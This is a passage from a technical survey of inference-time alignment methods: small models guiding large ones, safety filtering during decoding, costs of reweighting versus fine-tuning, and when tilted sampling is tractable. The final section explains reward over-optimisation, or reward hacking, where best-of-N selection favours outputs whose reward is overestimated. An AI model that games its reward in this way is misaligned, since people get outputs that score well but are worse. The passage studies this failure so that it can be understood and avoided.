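Whether nudging helps depends strongly on the pair of models. In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tested it with nine models on six benchmarks. On 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the unaligned Llama-3.1-8B solved 11% alone, 27% with guidance from Qwen3-1.7B and 59% with guidance from the smaller Gemma-3-1B. The fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B solved 87%. Some pairs did worse than their large model alone, including those in which one Qwen model guided another.

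Pairs in which the small model intervened more often tended to perform worse, and the correlation was statistically significant on three of the benchmarks. Gan and colleagues consider it risky for the small model to intervene on more than roughly 20% of tokens. They suggest that a bad token from the small model makes the large model less certain about what follows, which leads to more interventions. But limiting interventions to 15% of tokens lowered accuracy on GSM8K for all four pairs tested, for example from 67% to 58% when Llama guided Gemma. Frequent intervention therefore seems to be a symptom of bad guidance, and a short trial run can reveal it.

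At uncertain positions, BlendIn takes a weighted average of the small and large models' probabilities instead of using the small model's alone. The small model's weight is its highest token probability divided by the sum of both models' highest probabilities, plus a small bonus if the large model also assigns a high probability to the small model's choice. If the highest probabilities are 0.6 for the small model and 0.3 for the large one, the small model's weight is two thirds before any bonus.

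There is little evidence so far that blending is better than nudging. Gan and colleagues report improvements of up to 50%, but that figure is a rise from 10 to 15 correct responses out of 100. On the full test sets, six of nine results stayed the same and three rose by one or two percentage points, within the margin of error. Their tables also list two different accuracies for Llama guided by Qwen on the full GSM8K test, 29% and 12%, for what seem to be the same settings.

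### Letting a small model write the drafts

In guided speculative inference, the small model saves time instead of supplying the alignment. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, divide the work as in the experiments with exponential noise: a small model s writes n versions of the next reasoning step, and a large model p and a reward model evaluate them. The large model needs only one run per version because the text already exists. Each version y then gets the adjusted reward

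r(y) + β·log( p(y) / s(y) ),

and the sampler chooses among them by soft best-of-N. The second term corrects for drawing the candidates from the small model. If the chosen version's adjusted reward is below 0.5, the sampler discards all of them and the large model writes n versions itself.

Geuter and colleagues use a temperature of β = 0.05. At this setting, a step's reward falls by 0.5 if the large model assigns it a probability e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times lower than the small model does. This can happen to a correct step that the large model would have worded differently, and they give an example.

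They prove that the version without the threshold approaches the large model's tilted distribution as the number of candidates, n, grows. However, with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, their bound requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ candidates to guarantee a KL divergence of 0.1, even if the two models are identical. The experiments used at most 256, too few for the bound to show that their samples were close to the tilted distribution.

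A step took 1.21 seconds with Qwen3-1.7B as the small model, Qwen3-14B as the large one and 16 candidates per step, compared with 1.82 seconds when the large model wrote everything. The combined system completed 51% more steps per second, but its accuracy was about 3% lower in relative terms. It also wrote slightly more steps per problem. Across both model families, with 4 or 16 candidates, it saved 17% to 28% of the total time. The reward model takes up much of the remaining time.

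### Intervening only when necessary

Reweighting every token also changes responses that would have been fine. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026) avoids some of these changes by using the value only as a filter. A small network estimates the probability V that the finished response will be safe from the language model's internal state. The sampler draws a token from the base model and keeps it if V is at least a threshold c. Otherwise it draws again, and if every draw fails, it uses the drawn token with the highest V.

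The threshold c limits how often the filter disturbs a safe response. Suppose 90% of the base model's responses to a prompt are safe, so the initial odds of an unsafe response are 1 to 9. Among the responses that turn out to be safe, the average of these odds stays at 1/9 or below as the text grows. The inequality behind the sequential test for label shift then implies that the odds have at most a 1/9 chance of ever reaching 1, nine times their initial value. At c = 0.5, the filter intervenes only when the odds exceed 1, so it disturbs at most 11% of safe responses. At c = 0.3, the limit is about 5%. These limits are guaranteed only for the true V, so for a trained network Einbinder and colleagues choose c using a separate set of safe responses.

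The table gives the share of harmless responses for three sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Base model | Controlled decoding | Value filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

The comparison puts controlled decoding at a disadvantage because it ran with a weight of w = 0.2, the lowest that Einbinder and colleagues tried. Since V lies between 0 and 1, this weight can change the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by a factor of at most e^0.2 ≈ 1.22. The filter's settings, by contrast, allowed it to disturb between 45% and 85% of safe responses. The same Llama model also labelled the training data and evaluated the results, which could favour any method that learns from its labels.

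Einbinder and colleagues' tests over a range of settings are more informative. At similar levels of safety, the filter's responses stayed closer to the base model's than those from controlled decoding and ARGS did, and were about as helpful, sometimes more so.

### Choosing the weight on safety

When one reward measures helpfulness and another function measures harm, someone has to decide how much each should count. Chittepu and colleagues' method, LARA, derives the weight from a limit on harm. It uses the combined reward

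r(x) − λ·c(x),

where c is the cost, a number that a trained model gives to each response and that is higher for more harmful ones. The user sets a budget for the average cost, and LARA looks for the smallest λ that meets it. Under the tilted distribution, the average cost never rises as λ increases, so a simple binary search is enough.

Chittepu and colleagues generated 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts and reused them for every λ in the search. They estimated the average cost at each λ by weighting the responses by exp((r − λ·c)/β). The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B, with the average cost measured under best-of-20.

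| Cost budget | λ | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | – |

Best-of-20 met every budget for which a λ exists. Lowering the budget from −4.25 to −4.50 multiplies λ by ten, so helpfulness then counts for very little. No λ achieves −5.00 with this base model. A user can therefore see from the table when a safety target is close to the limit of what reweighting can do.

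The calculation is for complete responses. A token-level method that uses the same λ may miss the budget on average, because it doesn't sample from the tilted distribution. The result also depends on the cost model. When GPT-4o-mini rated the best-of-N responses, neither helpfulness nor harmlessness changed much with λ. Chittepu and colleagues point out that GPT-4o-mini's two ratings were strongly correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models), so it may not have distinguished the two qualities well.

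## When is reweighting preferable to fine-tuning?

The tilted distribution is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so fine-tuning and reweighting can share a target. Fine-tuning needs a lot of computation once, up front, but doesn't make each output slower to generate, while reweighting needs little or no training but extra computation for every output.

### The same target, reached by training

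Jiao and colleagues propose training a network towards the shared target without reinforcement learning. They draw outputs from the base model, weight each by exp(r/β), and train the network to maximise the weighted average of the outputs' log-probabilities. With enough outputs, the best-fitting network reproduces the tilted distribution. The weights are the same as in soft best-of-N, so when good outputs are rare, a few examples dominate the training. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem by drawing new outputs from the model as it improves.

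If the network can't represent the tilted distribution q* exactly, weighted training and reinforcement learning give different results. Weighted training minimises KL(q* ‖ q), which is infinite if the network never produces some output that q* contains. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(q ‖ q*). If q* contains two equally common kinds of output, this divergence is only log 2 ≈ 0.69 for a network that produces just one of them, so reinforcement learning can easily lose variety.

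For some popular algorithms, the optimum is also not the tilted distribution. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025) point this out for GRPO, which compares each output with others for the same prompt, in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*.

### When training pays for itself

Let T be the computation needed for training, a the computation per output of the tuned model, and s the computation per output of a reweighting method. For n outputs, fine-tuning takes T + n·a and reweighting takes n·s. The two are equal at

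n = T / (s − a).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine-tuning takes 100 GPU-hours (360,000 seconds), an ordinary image takes 3 seconds and a best-of-8 image takes 24. Fine-tuning saves 21 seconds per image, so it uses less computation overall after 360,000/21 ≈ 17,000 images. This threshold applies to each reward separately, because each needs its own fine-tuning run. For a million images with one reward, fine-tuning takes about 930 GPU-hours in total and best-of-8 about 6,700. If 100 customers each want 10,000 images with their own reward, fine-tuning takes about 10,800 GPU-hours and best-of-8 still takes 6,700.

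Slow test-time methods reach the break-even point much sooner. In *HyperAlign*, Xie, Guo and Gong (2026) trained a network for 8 GPU-hours to steer Stable Diffusion v1.5, after which each image took 5 seconds. Two methods that use the reward's gradient, DyMO and FreeDoM, took 162 and 120 seconds per image. By the formula, the break-even point is about 180 images compared with DyMO and 250 compared with FreeDoM.

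The formula assumes that both methods give equally good outputs, and s depends on the reward as well as the generator. Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of evaluation for Stable Diffusion XL in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*. The table also shows results on GenEval and on prompts that combine several unusual objects.

| Method | Network evaluations | Reward evaluations | GenEval | Unusual combinations |
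|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 200 | 1 | 54.0 | 55.4 |
| Best-of-4 | 800 | 4 | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| Best-of-8 | 1,600 | 8 | 69.2 | 62.7 |
| Feynman–Kac steering, 4 particles | 800 | 24 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| SVDD, 4 candidates | 794 | 396 | 56.2 | 58.3 |
| TRAILMIX, 4 particles | 928 | 12 | 69.4 | 69.0 |

TRAILMIX finishes generating each particle in a few coarse steps and applies the reward to this preview, which is clearer than a one-step guess of the final sample. It matched best-of-8 on GenEval with 42% fewer network evaluations. If the reward were a slow simulation, though, best-of-8 would take less time because it needs only eight reward evaluations.

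Evaluating the reward takes a larger share of the computation when the generator is fast. FLUX.2-klein, for example, makes an image in four steps. *RadAG* (2026) reports that running SVDD on it with five candidates per step took 19 passes of the generator per image, 21 of the decoder that turns the generator's output into pixels, and 20 of the reward model.

### Access, changing rewards and speed

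Fine-tuning is impossible without access to the model's weights, but best-of-N still works, and so does QAlign if the model can continue a given text. The results are not necessarily worse, since QAlign did slightly better on average than majority voting with a preference-tuned version of the same model.

Reweighting is also attractive when the reward changes often, since a new reward needs no new training run. Potaptchik and colleagues steered one generator with several models of human preferences. Even their lowest-compute version beat best-of-1,000 on every one, with over 100 times fewer network evaluations. The temperature can also vary by prompt. TRAILMIX looks for the highest temperature at which the weighted average reward reaches a target, so prompts that the base model already handles well get a weaker tilt.

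The case for fine-tuning is strong when many people use the same reward and want quick results. In Xie, Guo and Gong's tests, a model tuned with the reinforcement learning method DanceGRPO nearly matched DyMO on HPS, the reward both used (0.2925 against 0.2944), and on ImageReward (0.689 against 0.694). The tuned model took 3 seconds per image, while DyMO took 162. Extra GPUs can shorten the wait for best-of-N, but they don't reduce the total computation.

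A tuned model also needs no reward model at deployment, which matters if the reward is slow, secret or based on human ratings. And training can make rare successes common. Jin and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on GenEval's own measure raised the share of images with objects in the right positions from 23% to 94%. Best-of-N would need at least 11 draws per prompt to reach 94% from an average success rate of 23%, even with a perfectly accurate reward.

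### Gradients and diversity

A model can be fine-tuned on a reward that has no gradient, but not with some of the fastest methods. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with 40 simple animal prompts. It used an aesthetic rating as the reward and measured diversity as the average perceptual distance between images. DRaFT trains with the reward's gradient, while DDPO uses reinforcement learning and needs only the reward's values. DAS, the particle method with tempering, leaves the model's weights unchanged. DAV and DAV-KL are Lee and colleagues' own methods.

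| Method | Aesthetic rating | Diversity | ImageReward | Training, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 | – |
| DDPO | 6.84 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 72.2 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 | – |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 82.4 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 | 98.7 |

DRaFT reached a higher reward than DDPO with about a fortieth of the computation. The gap may be smaller elsewhere. In *FewStepRL* (2026), which tunes generators that need only a few steps, a training iteration took 219 to 268 seconds with methods that use the reward's gradient and 304 to 435 seconds with the other methods. Only part of the video reward in that paper was differentiable, so the gradient methods couldn't use all of it.

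The comparison between DRaFT and DAS is the best evidence here that reweighting preserves diversity, because both reached the same reward, but DAS kept all of the base model's diversity while DRaFT kept about 70%. DAS did far worse in Xie, Guo and Gong's tests, where it lowered HPS, the reward it was supposed to raise, from 0.2500 to 0.2387. The drop is probably due to unsuitable settings rather than a general weakness, but it shows that these methods can need careful tuning.

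### Training on searched samples

DAV combines search with fine-tuning by repeating two steps. The first is a search much like SVDD with the one-step guess, but it also shifts the candidates along the reward's gradient if there is one. The second trains the model to make the resulting paths more likely. Lee and colleagues derive this as variational expectation-maximisation, where the path to a good output is the unobserved quantity.

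Each round tilts the model from the previous round. If both steps were exact, k rounds would give a distribution proportional to p·exp(k·r/β), so adding rounds would have the same effect as lowering the temperature. In the three-response example, two rounds at β = 1 would give the tilted distribution at β = 0.5. DAV-KL limits this drift by penalizing moves away from the original model. In the table, it has a lower aesthetic rating than DAV but more diversity and a higher ImageReward.

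When Lee and colleagues kept searching with the original model instead of the updated one, the aesthetic rating did not rise in the same way, so repeated training on better samples seems to matter. For the compressibility reward, which has no gradient, DAV-KL did better than DDPO with half the computation (14.3 GPU-hours versus 28.7).

On DNA enhancers, DAV, which trains on searched samples, also beat SVDD, which only searches, in predicted activity (7.71 against 5.06) and diversity (87.9 against 64.7). So a test-time method doesn't always preserve more diversity than fine-tuning, especially if it searches greedily. However, SVDD's sequences resembled highly active natural enhancers more closely, with a correlation of 0.68 for the frequencies of three-letter fragments, against 0.40 for DAV.

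Continuing the search after training raised the aesthetic rating of DAV's tuned image model from 8.04 to 9.18, but this tilts the tuned model's distribution further. To sample from the base model's tilted distribution instead, we can use the tuned model as a proposal and correct the mismatch with importance weights, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) do in *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion*.

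When whole outputs are drawn from a tuned model q, each has weight p(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/q(x). Suppose fine-tuning at β = 0.5 gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 instead of the target 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. The weights are then 6.0, 7.4 and 9.1, so ten draws are equivalent to about 9.8 equally weighted ones, compared with only 2.2 for ten draws from the base model. An imperfectly tuned model can thus greatly reduce the number of draws needed for reweighting, and reweighting can correct the model's remaining error.

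### Weight changes for each input

HyperAlign trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, that takes in the prompt, the current noisy image and the step number, and outputs changes to the generator's weights. Each change is the product of two thin matrices (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the hypernetwork's output small. The changes can differ for every prompt and step, while ordinary fine-tuning uses the same weights throughout.

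Training uses the reward's gradient and also pulls the generator towards images that people preferred. Without this pull, HPS on Stable Diffusion v1.5 rose from 0.296 to 0.313, but CLIP's measure of how well images match their prompts fell from 0.285 to 0.250.

On FLUX, HyperAlign, which updates the model's weights during generation, reached an HPS of 0.361 in 20 seconds per image. DanceGRPO, an ordinary fine-tuning method, reached 0.353 in 15 seconds, and best-of-20 reached 0.311 in 300 seconds. HyperAlign also kept more diversity than DanceGRPO (0.497 against 0.466, with 0.538 for the base model). When HyperAlign computed the weight changes only once per image, the time fell to 16 seconds and HPS fell to 0.353, the same as DanceGRPO. Its advantage in reward over ordinary fine-tuning therefore came from updating the weights repeatedly during generation.

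Other methods leave the generator's weights unchanged and train only a separate network to steer it. Kim, Yoon and colleagues train a value network for discrete diffusion models that adds less than 5% to the computation of a generator pass. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) trains a network that steers an image generator away from copying its training images. Training took about 15 hours on one GPU, and using the network increased the time to generate an image from 2.30 to 2.93 seconds.

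### Mixing a tuned model with its base

A tuned model normally has a fixed strength of alignment. Jin and colleagues' Reinforcement Learning Guidance makes it adjustable by running the tuned model and its base at every step and combining their predictions:

(1 − w)·(base prediction) + w·(tuned prediction).

Setting w = 0 gives the base model and w = 1 the tuned one. If the tuned model has exactly reached the tilted distribution, then

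p(x)^(1−w)·(p(x)·exp(r(x)/β))^w = p(x)·exp(w·r(x)/β),

so w changes the temperature from β to β/w without further training. Running two models takes about twice the computation per step.

The samples don't exactly follow this product, for the same reason as in classifier-free guidance. In the example with starts A and B, mixing with w = 2 gives A 70% of the time instead of the correct 79%.

In Jin and colleagues' tests, values of w somewhat above 1 often helped. A tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5's GenEval score rose from 93.2% at w = 1 to 94.4% at w = 1.4. For a model tuned to write text in images, accuracy rose from 88.6% at w = 1 to 93.0% at w = 2.8, while the aesthetic rating fell from 5.20 to 5.00. For a third model, tuned to produce images that compress badly, the file-size ratio rose from 1.35 at w = 1 to 1.43 at w = 1.6, then fell to 1.37 at w = 3. Under exact tilting, the expected reward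 can't fall as w rises, so this fall suggests that w isn't a reliable temperature at high values.

### Borrowing the change from a smaller model

The tuned model and its base can also steer a different generator, much as small aligned language models can guide larger ones. Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, do this with flow models, which predict the direction and speed, or velocity, at which a noisy image should move. Their method, AlignGraft, uses

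large model's velocity + w·(small tuned velocity − small base velocity).

As with language models, the difference reflects the small model's soft value, which may not be right for the large model. The models must also use the same compressed representation of images, which usually limits the method to one model family.

Xie, Zhang and Gong used a pair of 2.5-billion-parameter models to steer an 8-billion-parameter model. Steering raised the larger model's GenEval score from 0.68 to 0.90, but the small tuned model alone scored 0.93, so steering the large model had no advantage over using the small one on this measure. With a pair tuned on PickScore, however, the steered large model had a higher HPS than the small tuned model (0.336 against 0.332). The same was true for video, where a pair of 1.3-billion-parameter models raised the HPS of a 14-billion-parameter model from 0.229 to 0.284, compared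 with 0.278 for the small tuned model.

AlignGraft needs no reward at deployment, but it adds two small-model runs to each step. If computation is proportional to parameter count, this adds about 19% for the video models and 63% for the image models. Large values of w made images worse, with the PickScore pair producing garish colours and the GenEval pair putting objects on plain white backgrounds. For heavy use with one fixed reward, Xie, Zhang and Gong suggest training the large model on the steered distribution, which would remove the extra computation.

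## For which rewards can the reweighted distribution be sampled efficiently?

Most of the samplers described so far either do not sample from the tilted distribution or may need an exponential number of samples to do so. For some rewards, the tilted distribution can be sampled exactly and quickly, but for others, no fast algorithm exists under standard assumptions.

*Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) makes the question precise. Suppose a diffusion model returns the exact gradient ∇ log p(xᵢ) for any noisy image at any noise level, each output consists of d numbers, and the reward is a known formula. Can an algorithm sample from the tilted distribution, up to a small error, in time polynomial in d? Exponential time would be impractical, because a 512 × 512 colour image has d = 786,432.

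Without a reward, the distribution can be sampled efficiently. According to *Query Lower Bounds for Diffusion Sampling* (2026), about d evaluations of the gradient of the log density are enough in d dimensions under standard assumptions, and every algorithm needs at least about √d. With a reward, the sampler also needs the gradient of the soft value, which requires averaging over all possible endings of the sampling process. This average can also be found by solving a differential equation, but *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* notes that this is no easier than computing it directly.

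### Linear rewards

A linear reward r(x) = b·x is a weighted sum of the output's coordinates, such as the average brightness of an image. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a noisy image xᵢ came from the clean image x₀ is proportional to

p(x₀)·exp( aᵢ·(xᵢ·x₀)/(1 − aᵢ²) − aᵢ²·‖x₀‖²/(2(1 − aᵢ²)) ).

The noisy image appears only in a term that is linear in x₀, so it already acts like a linear reward. Tilting adds b·x₀/β to the exponent, which has the same effect as replacing xᵢ with

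xᵢ′ = xᵢ + ((1 − aᵢ²)/aᵢ)·b/β.

The tilted model's guess at the clean image is therefore the base model's guess for the shifted input xᵢ′. The gradient also has a closed form:

∇ log p*(xᵢ) = ∇ log p(xᵢ′) + b/(aᵢ·β).

Suppose the only outputs are −1 and 1, with equal probability, and r(x) = x. At β = 1, the tilted distribution gives 1 a probability of 0.88, so its mean is 0.76. A noisy value of 0 carries no information about the output, so the base model predicts 0 and the tilted model's prediction should be 0.76. When noise makes up half of the variance, the formula shifts the input from 0 to 0.71, where the base model predicts 0.76.

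An exact sample therefore takes no more network runs than an ordinary one. *Technical Note on Relating Scores of Tilted Distributions* (McDonald, 2026) extends the formula to rewards of the form b·x − (s/2)·‖x‖², which penalise distance from zero equally in all directions. This form includes rewards for closeness to a given output. The new term combines with the second term in the exponent, so the sampler evaluates the base model at a shifted input and a lower noise level. For example, with s = 1 and β = 1, noise that makes up half of the variance falls to a third of it.

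### Positive quadratic rewards

The reward r(x) = ½(w·x)² favours outputs far from zero along the direction w, on either side. Moitra and colleagues mention such bonuses as a common way to find rare or novel outputs. Their algorithm uses an identity from physics, the Hubbard–Stratonovich transform: exp(u²/2) is the average of exp(z·u) over a standard normal z. With u = w·x and β = 1, the tilted distribution is therefore a mixture of linear tilts, one for each z. The algorithm works as follows:

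1. Lay a grid over the plausible values of z.
2. For each z, estimate Z(z), the average of exp(z·(w·x)) under the base model.
3. Choose a z with probability proportional to Z(z)·exp(−z²/2).
4. Sample from the linear tilt with reward z·(w·x).

Step 2 could require exponentially many samples from the base model, because rare outputs may dominate the average. The algorithm instead raises the tilt from zero to z in small steps. At each step, it uses samples from the current tilted distribution to estimate the ratio of the next normalizing constant to the current one. Each ratio lies between 1/e and e, so a few samples estimate it well. The product of the ratios is Z(z), so if Z(z) is a billion, the algorithm needs at least 21 ratios.

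Alternating between drawing z given x and x given z would be simpler, but it can get stuck. If the base model has one cluster on each side of zero, a positive x makes a positive z likely, which makes the next x likely to be positive too.

If the reward depends on several directions, the grid needs one dimension for each, so its size grows exponentially with the number of directions. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. Moitra and colleagues prove that sampling is intractable for positive quadratic rewards in all d directions, because such rewards can encode the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

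### Negative quadratic rewards

Changing the sign gives the reward r(x) = −c·(w·x)², which is highest at the target w·x = 0. Sampling can then be intractable even with a single direction w. The proof uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether d whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

The base model flips d fair coins, each giving −1 or 1, to assign each of the d numbers to one of two groups. Its gradients are easy to compute exactly, so the difficulty does not come from the base model. If w lists the numbers, then w·x is the difference between the two groups' sums. The reward −(d + 5)·(w·x)² is zero for an equal split and at most −(d + 5) for any other. There are at most 2ᵈ unequal splits, so their weights exp(reward) add up to at most 2ᵈ·exp(−(d + 5)), which is less than 0.01. If an equal split exists, swapping the groups gives another, so the tilted distribution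 gives equal splits a total probability of at least 200/201. A single sample is then almost certain to be an equal split.

Two of the eight possible assignments split the numbers 3, 1 and 2 equally (3 against 1 + 2, either way round). Every other assignment has a reward of −32 or lower, so the tilted distribution puts almost all its probability on the two equal splits.

A fast sampler for all such rewards would thus solve the partition problem, which is NP-hard. The theorem assumes that randomised algorithms can't solve all NP problems in polynomial time, as most computer scientists believe. It also relies on numbers that are exponentially large in d, because the partition problem is easy for small ones. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both d and the magnitude of the reward's coefficients. Moitra and colleagues think such an algorithm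 is unlikely to exist, but leave the question open.

The same kind of reward arises when we measure one property of an unknown image with some noise and want to sample images that fit the measurement. Exponentially large coefficients then correspond to an exponentially precise measurement. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves that rejection sampling takes time exponential only in the number of measurements, provided that the noise isn't too small and the measured values aren't very unusual. Under these conditions, sampling with a single measurement is therefore tractable.

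Gupta and colleagues show that sampling can also be hard with moderate noise and typical measured values when there are many measurements. In their example, one half of each output encodes a random string, and the other half encodes the result of applying a one-way function to that string. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and cryptography depends on the assumption that they exist. Generating an output is easy because we can pick the string first and then apply the function. But sampling an output that fits a measured second half requires inverting the function.

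*Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport* (Bruna and Han, 2024) describes cases that remain tractable. For a base model of coin flips, its method works as long as the penalty's largest and smallest eigenvalues (its strengths in the most and least penalised directions) differ by less than 1. In the example with 3, 1 and 2, they differ by 224. In McDonald's case they are equal, which fits with his penalty being easy for any base model.

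### Convex rewards in a few directions

The sign matters because a mixture of linear tilts always corresponds to a convex reward, one that curves upwards like u², so it cannot produce a peak in the middle. In their second paper, Moitra and colleagues show that linear tilts are enough for any convex reward that depends on only k directions and has a limited slope. One example is the maximum of several linear rewards.

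Their algorithm covers the reward from above and then corrects the excess:

1. Place m grid points in the k-dimensional space of relevant directions, and take the reward's tangent plane at each.
2. Add up the exponentials of the planes, take the logarithm and add 1. The result, G, is never below the reward and never exceeds it by more than 1 + log m.
3. Sample from the distribution tilted by G. Since exp(G) is a sum of exponentials of linear functions, this is a mixture of m linear tilts.
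4. Accept the sample x with probability exp(r(x) − G(x)), and otherwise draw again.

The acceptance probability is at least 1/(e·m), so each accepted sample takes at most about 2.7·m draws on average. If the slope is at most L and the relevant part of the output stays within a distance R of zero, (1 + 4LR/β)ᵏ grid points are enough for k directions. With L = 1, R = 5 and β = 1, this gives 21 points for one direction, 441 for two and about 17 trillion for ten. The running time grows only polynomially with the dimension d.

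Lowering the temperature also adds much less computation than it does in ordinary rejection sampling. At β = 0.1, one direction requires 201 grid points and at most about 550 draws. Rejection sampling from the base model could take up to e¹⁰⁰ draws for the same reward.

### Moving samples instead of reweighting them

The tilted distribution is the optimum only if we measure closeness to the base model by KL divergence. Moitra and colleagues also study the objective

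E_q[r(x)] − λ·W²(q, p),

where W² is the squared transport distance, the smallest average squared distance by which we must move samples from p to turn them into samples from q. Each sample can then be improved independently of the others. The optimal method draws y from the base model and moves it to the point x that maximises r(x) − λ·‖x − y‖².

In their example, the base distribution has two equally common clusters, centred at −2 and 2 with standard deviation 0.7, and the reward is −0.15(x − 2)². With λ = 0.15, the best move takes a point y halfway towards 2, to 1 + y/2. The table compares the resulting distribution with the tilted distribution at β = 1.

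| | Centre of left cluster | Share in left cluster | Centre of right cluster | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −2 | 50% | 2 | −1.27 |
| Tilted | −1.49 | 11% | 2 | −0.26 |
| Transported | 0 | 50% | 2 | −0.32 |

The expected rewards are similar, but tilting makes the left cluster rare, while transport moves all of that cluster's samples to 0. The base density at 0 is about a thirtieth of the density at −2 or 2. If the clusters were two kinds of photograph, the point halfway between them might be a blurred mixture of both. Transport preserves the proportions of the clusters but can create outputs that the base model would almost never produce.

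The choice of distance also changes which rewards are tractable. Under transport, finding the best move for a concave (downward-curving) reward is a standard convex optimisation problem, even for the negative quadratic rewards that make tilting hard. Positive quadratic rewards in many directions can be hard under transport, at least when the distance is capped rather than penalised. Rewards that depend on only a few directions are tractable whatever their shape, provided that their slope is bounded.

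Transport doesn't solve the partition problem, though. Suppose all three coins give 1, which puts 3, 1 and 2 in the same group. A strong reward moves this output from (1, 1, 1) to about (−0.29, 0.57, 0.14). There w·x is zero, but the coordinates are no longer −1 or 1, so the result isn't a valid split.

### Learned models and typical cases

All of Moitra and colleagues' algorithms assume exact gradients, but a trained network's gradients have errors. Like a guiding classifier's errors, these may be larger on the images that a tilted sampler visits than on images from the base model. How they affect tilting is largely an open question.

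Gu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Tractability Landscape of Sampling with Inexact Scores*, show that a sampler given an estimated gradient at only one noise level can sample from the wrong distribution even when the estimate's average error is small. If two normal distributions have centres far apart, an estimated gradient can be correct near both centres. Its average error is then tiny under either distribution, so no algorithm can tell from the estimate which is the right one. Ordinary diffusion sampling avoids this problem because it also uses high noise levels, where the two distributions overlap and no estimate can be accurate for both.

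Linear tilts use all noise levels, but they shift the network's input by b/β times (1 − aᵢ²)/aᵢ, which is 0.71 when noise makes up half of the variance and 9.9 when it makes up 99%. Early in generation, the sampler may therefore evaluate the network on inputs far from its training data.

Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues tested linear tilts on real models in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026). Few useful rewards are linear in pixels, but a common aesthetic rating is linear in CLIP's internal representation of an image. They trained a model to generate images together with these representations, and shifted only the representations. The table compares methods at similar ratings. Realism is the share of images that lie close to real photographs of the same class.

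| Method | Aesthetic rating | Realism | GPU-seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.71 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Linear tilt | 5.37 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Best-of-16 | 5.41 | 0.60 | about 5 |
| DPS | 5.47 | 0.56 | 3.8 |
| Feynman–Kac steering, 16 particles | 5.46 | 0.60 | 4.8 |

The linear tilt nearly matched best-of-16 with a sixteenth of the computation. Up to the tilt strength that achieved this, its images also matched an estimate of the exact tilt in rating and realism. Stronger tilts made the images less realistic, and steering then preserved realism better.

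The experiments also show the effect of network errors. CLIP's representations all have the same length after rescaling, so a small penalty on length changes the inputs at which the sampler evaluates the network without changing the target distribution. Different penalties nevertheless gave very different images. In a separate test, Karczewski and colleagues trained a language model for molecules to accept linear rewards as an input. The trained model's KL divergence from the exact tilt was still about half that of the untilted model.

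If a reward isn't linear, we can tilt the base model by a linear approximation of the reward instead. When the reward and its approximation are jointly normal under the base model, the divergence between the approximate and true tilts is 1 − R² times the divergence of the base model from the true tilt, where R² is the share of the reward's variance that the approximation explains. For three molecular properties, R² was between 0.75 and 0.80, so by this formula 20% to 25% of the divergence remains.

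Most rewards in use fall outside both kinds of theorem. A neural network trained on human preferences is usually neither linear nor convex and depends on many directions, but there is no reason to think that it encodes a partition problem or a one-way function. Gupta and colleagues' result implies that a polynomial number of particles is not enough for sequential Monte Carlo in general. So when four particles improve an image model, either the images and the reward have some structure that makes sampling easier, or the method is raising the reward without coming close to the tilted distribution.

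## What happens when the reward is wrong?

Even exact samples from the tilted distribution can be poor if the reward is wrong. Learned rewards contain errors, and selecting outputs with high rewards tends to favour those whose rewards are overestimated. This leads to reward over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, in which the measured reward that the sampler uses keeps rising while the true reward, the quality people want, stalls or falls.

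### Why selection favours errors

Suppose 1 response in 1,000 wrongly gets the highest reward. Best-of-N returns such a response whenever its N draws include one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ᴺ, which is about 1% for N = 10, 10% for N = 100 and 63% for N = 1,000, although the reward model is the same each time.

Drawing more candidates also makes it more likely that one of them is good, so quality can rise before it falls. Say 79.9% of the base model's responses are poor and have a measured reward of 0, 20% are good and have a measured reward of 1, and the remaining 0.1% are worthless but have a measured reward of 2.

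| Method | Poor | Good | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.9% | 20.0% | 0.1% |
| Best-of-10 | 10.6% | 88.4% | 1.0% |
| Best-of-24 | 0.5% | 97.2% | 2.4% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
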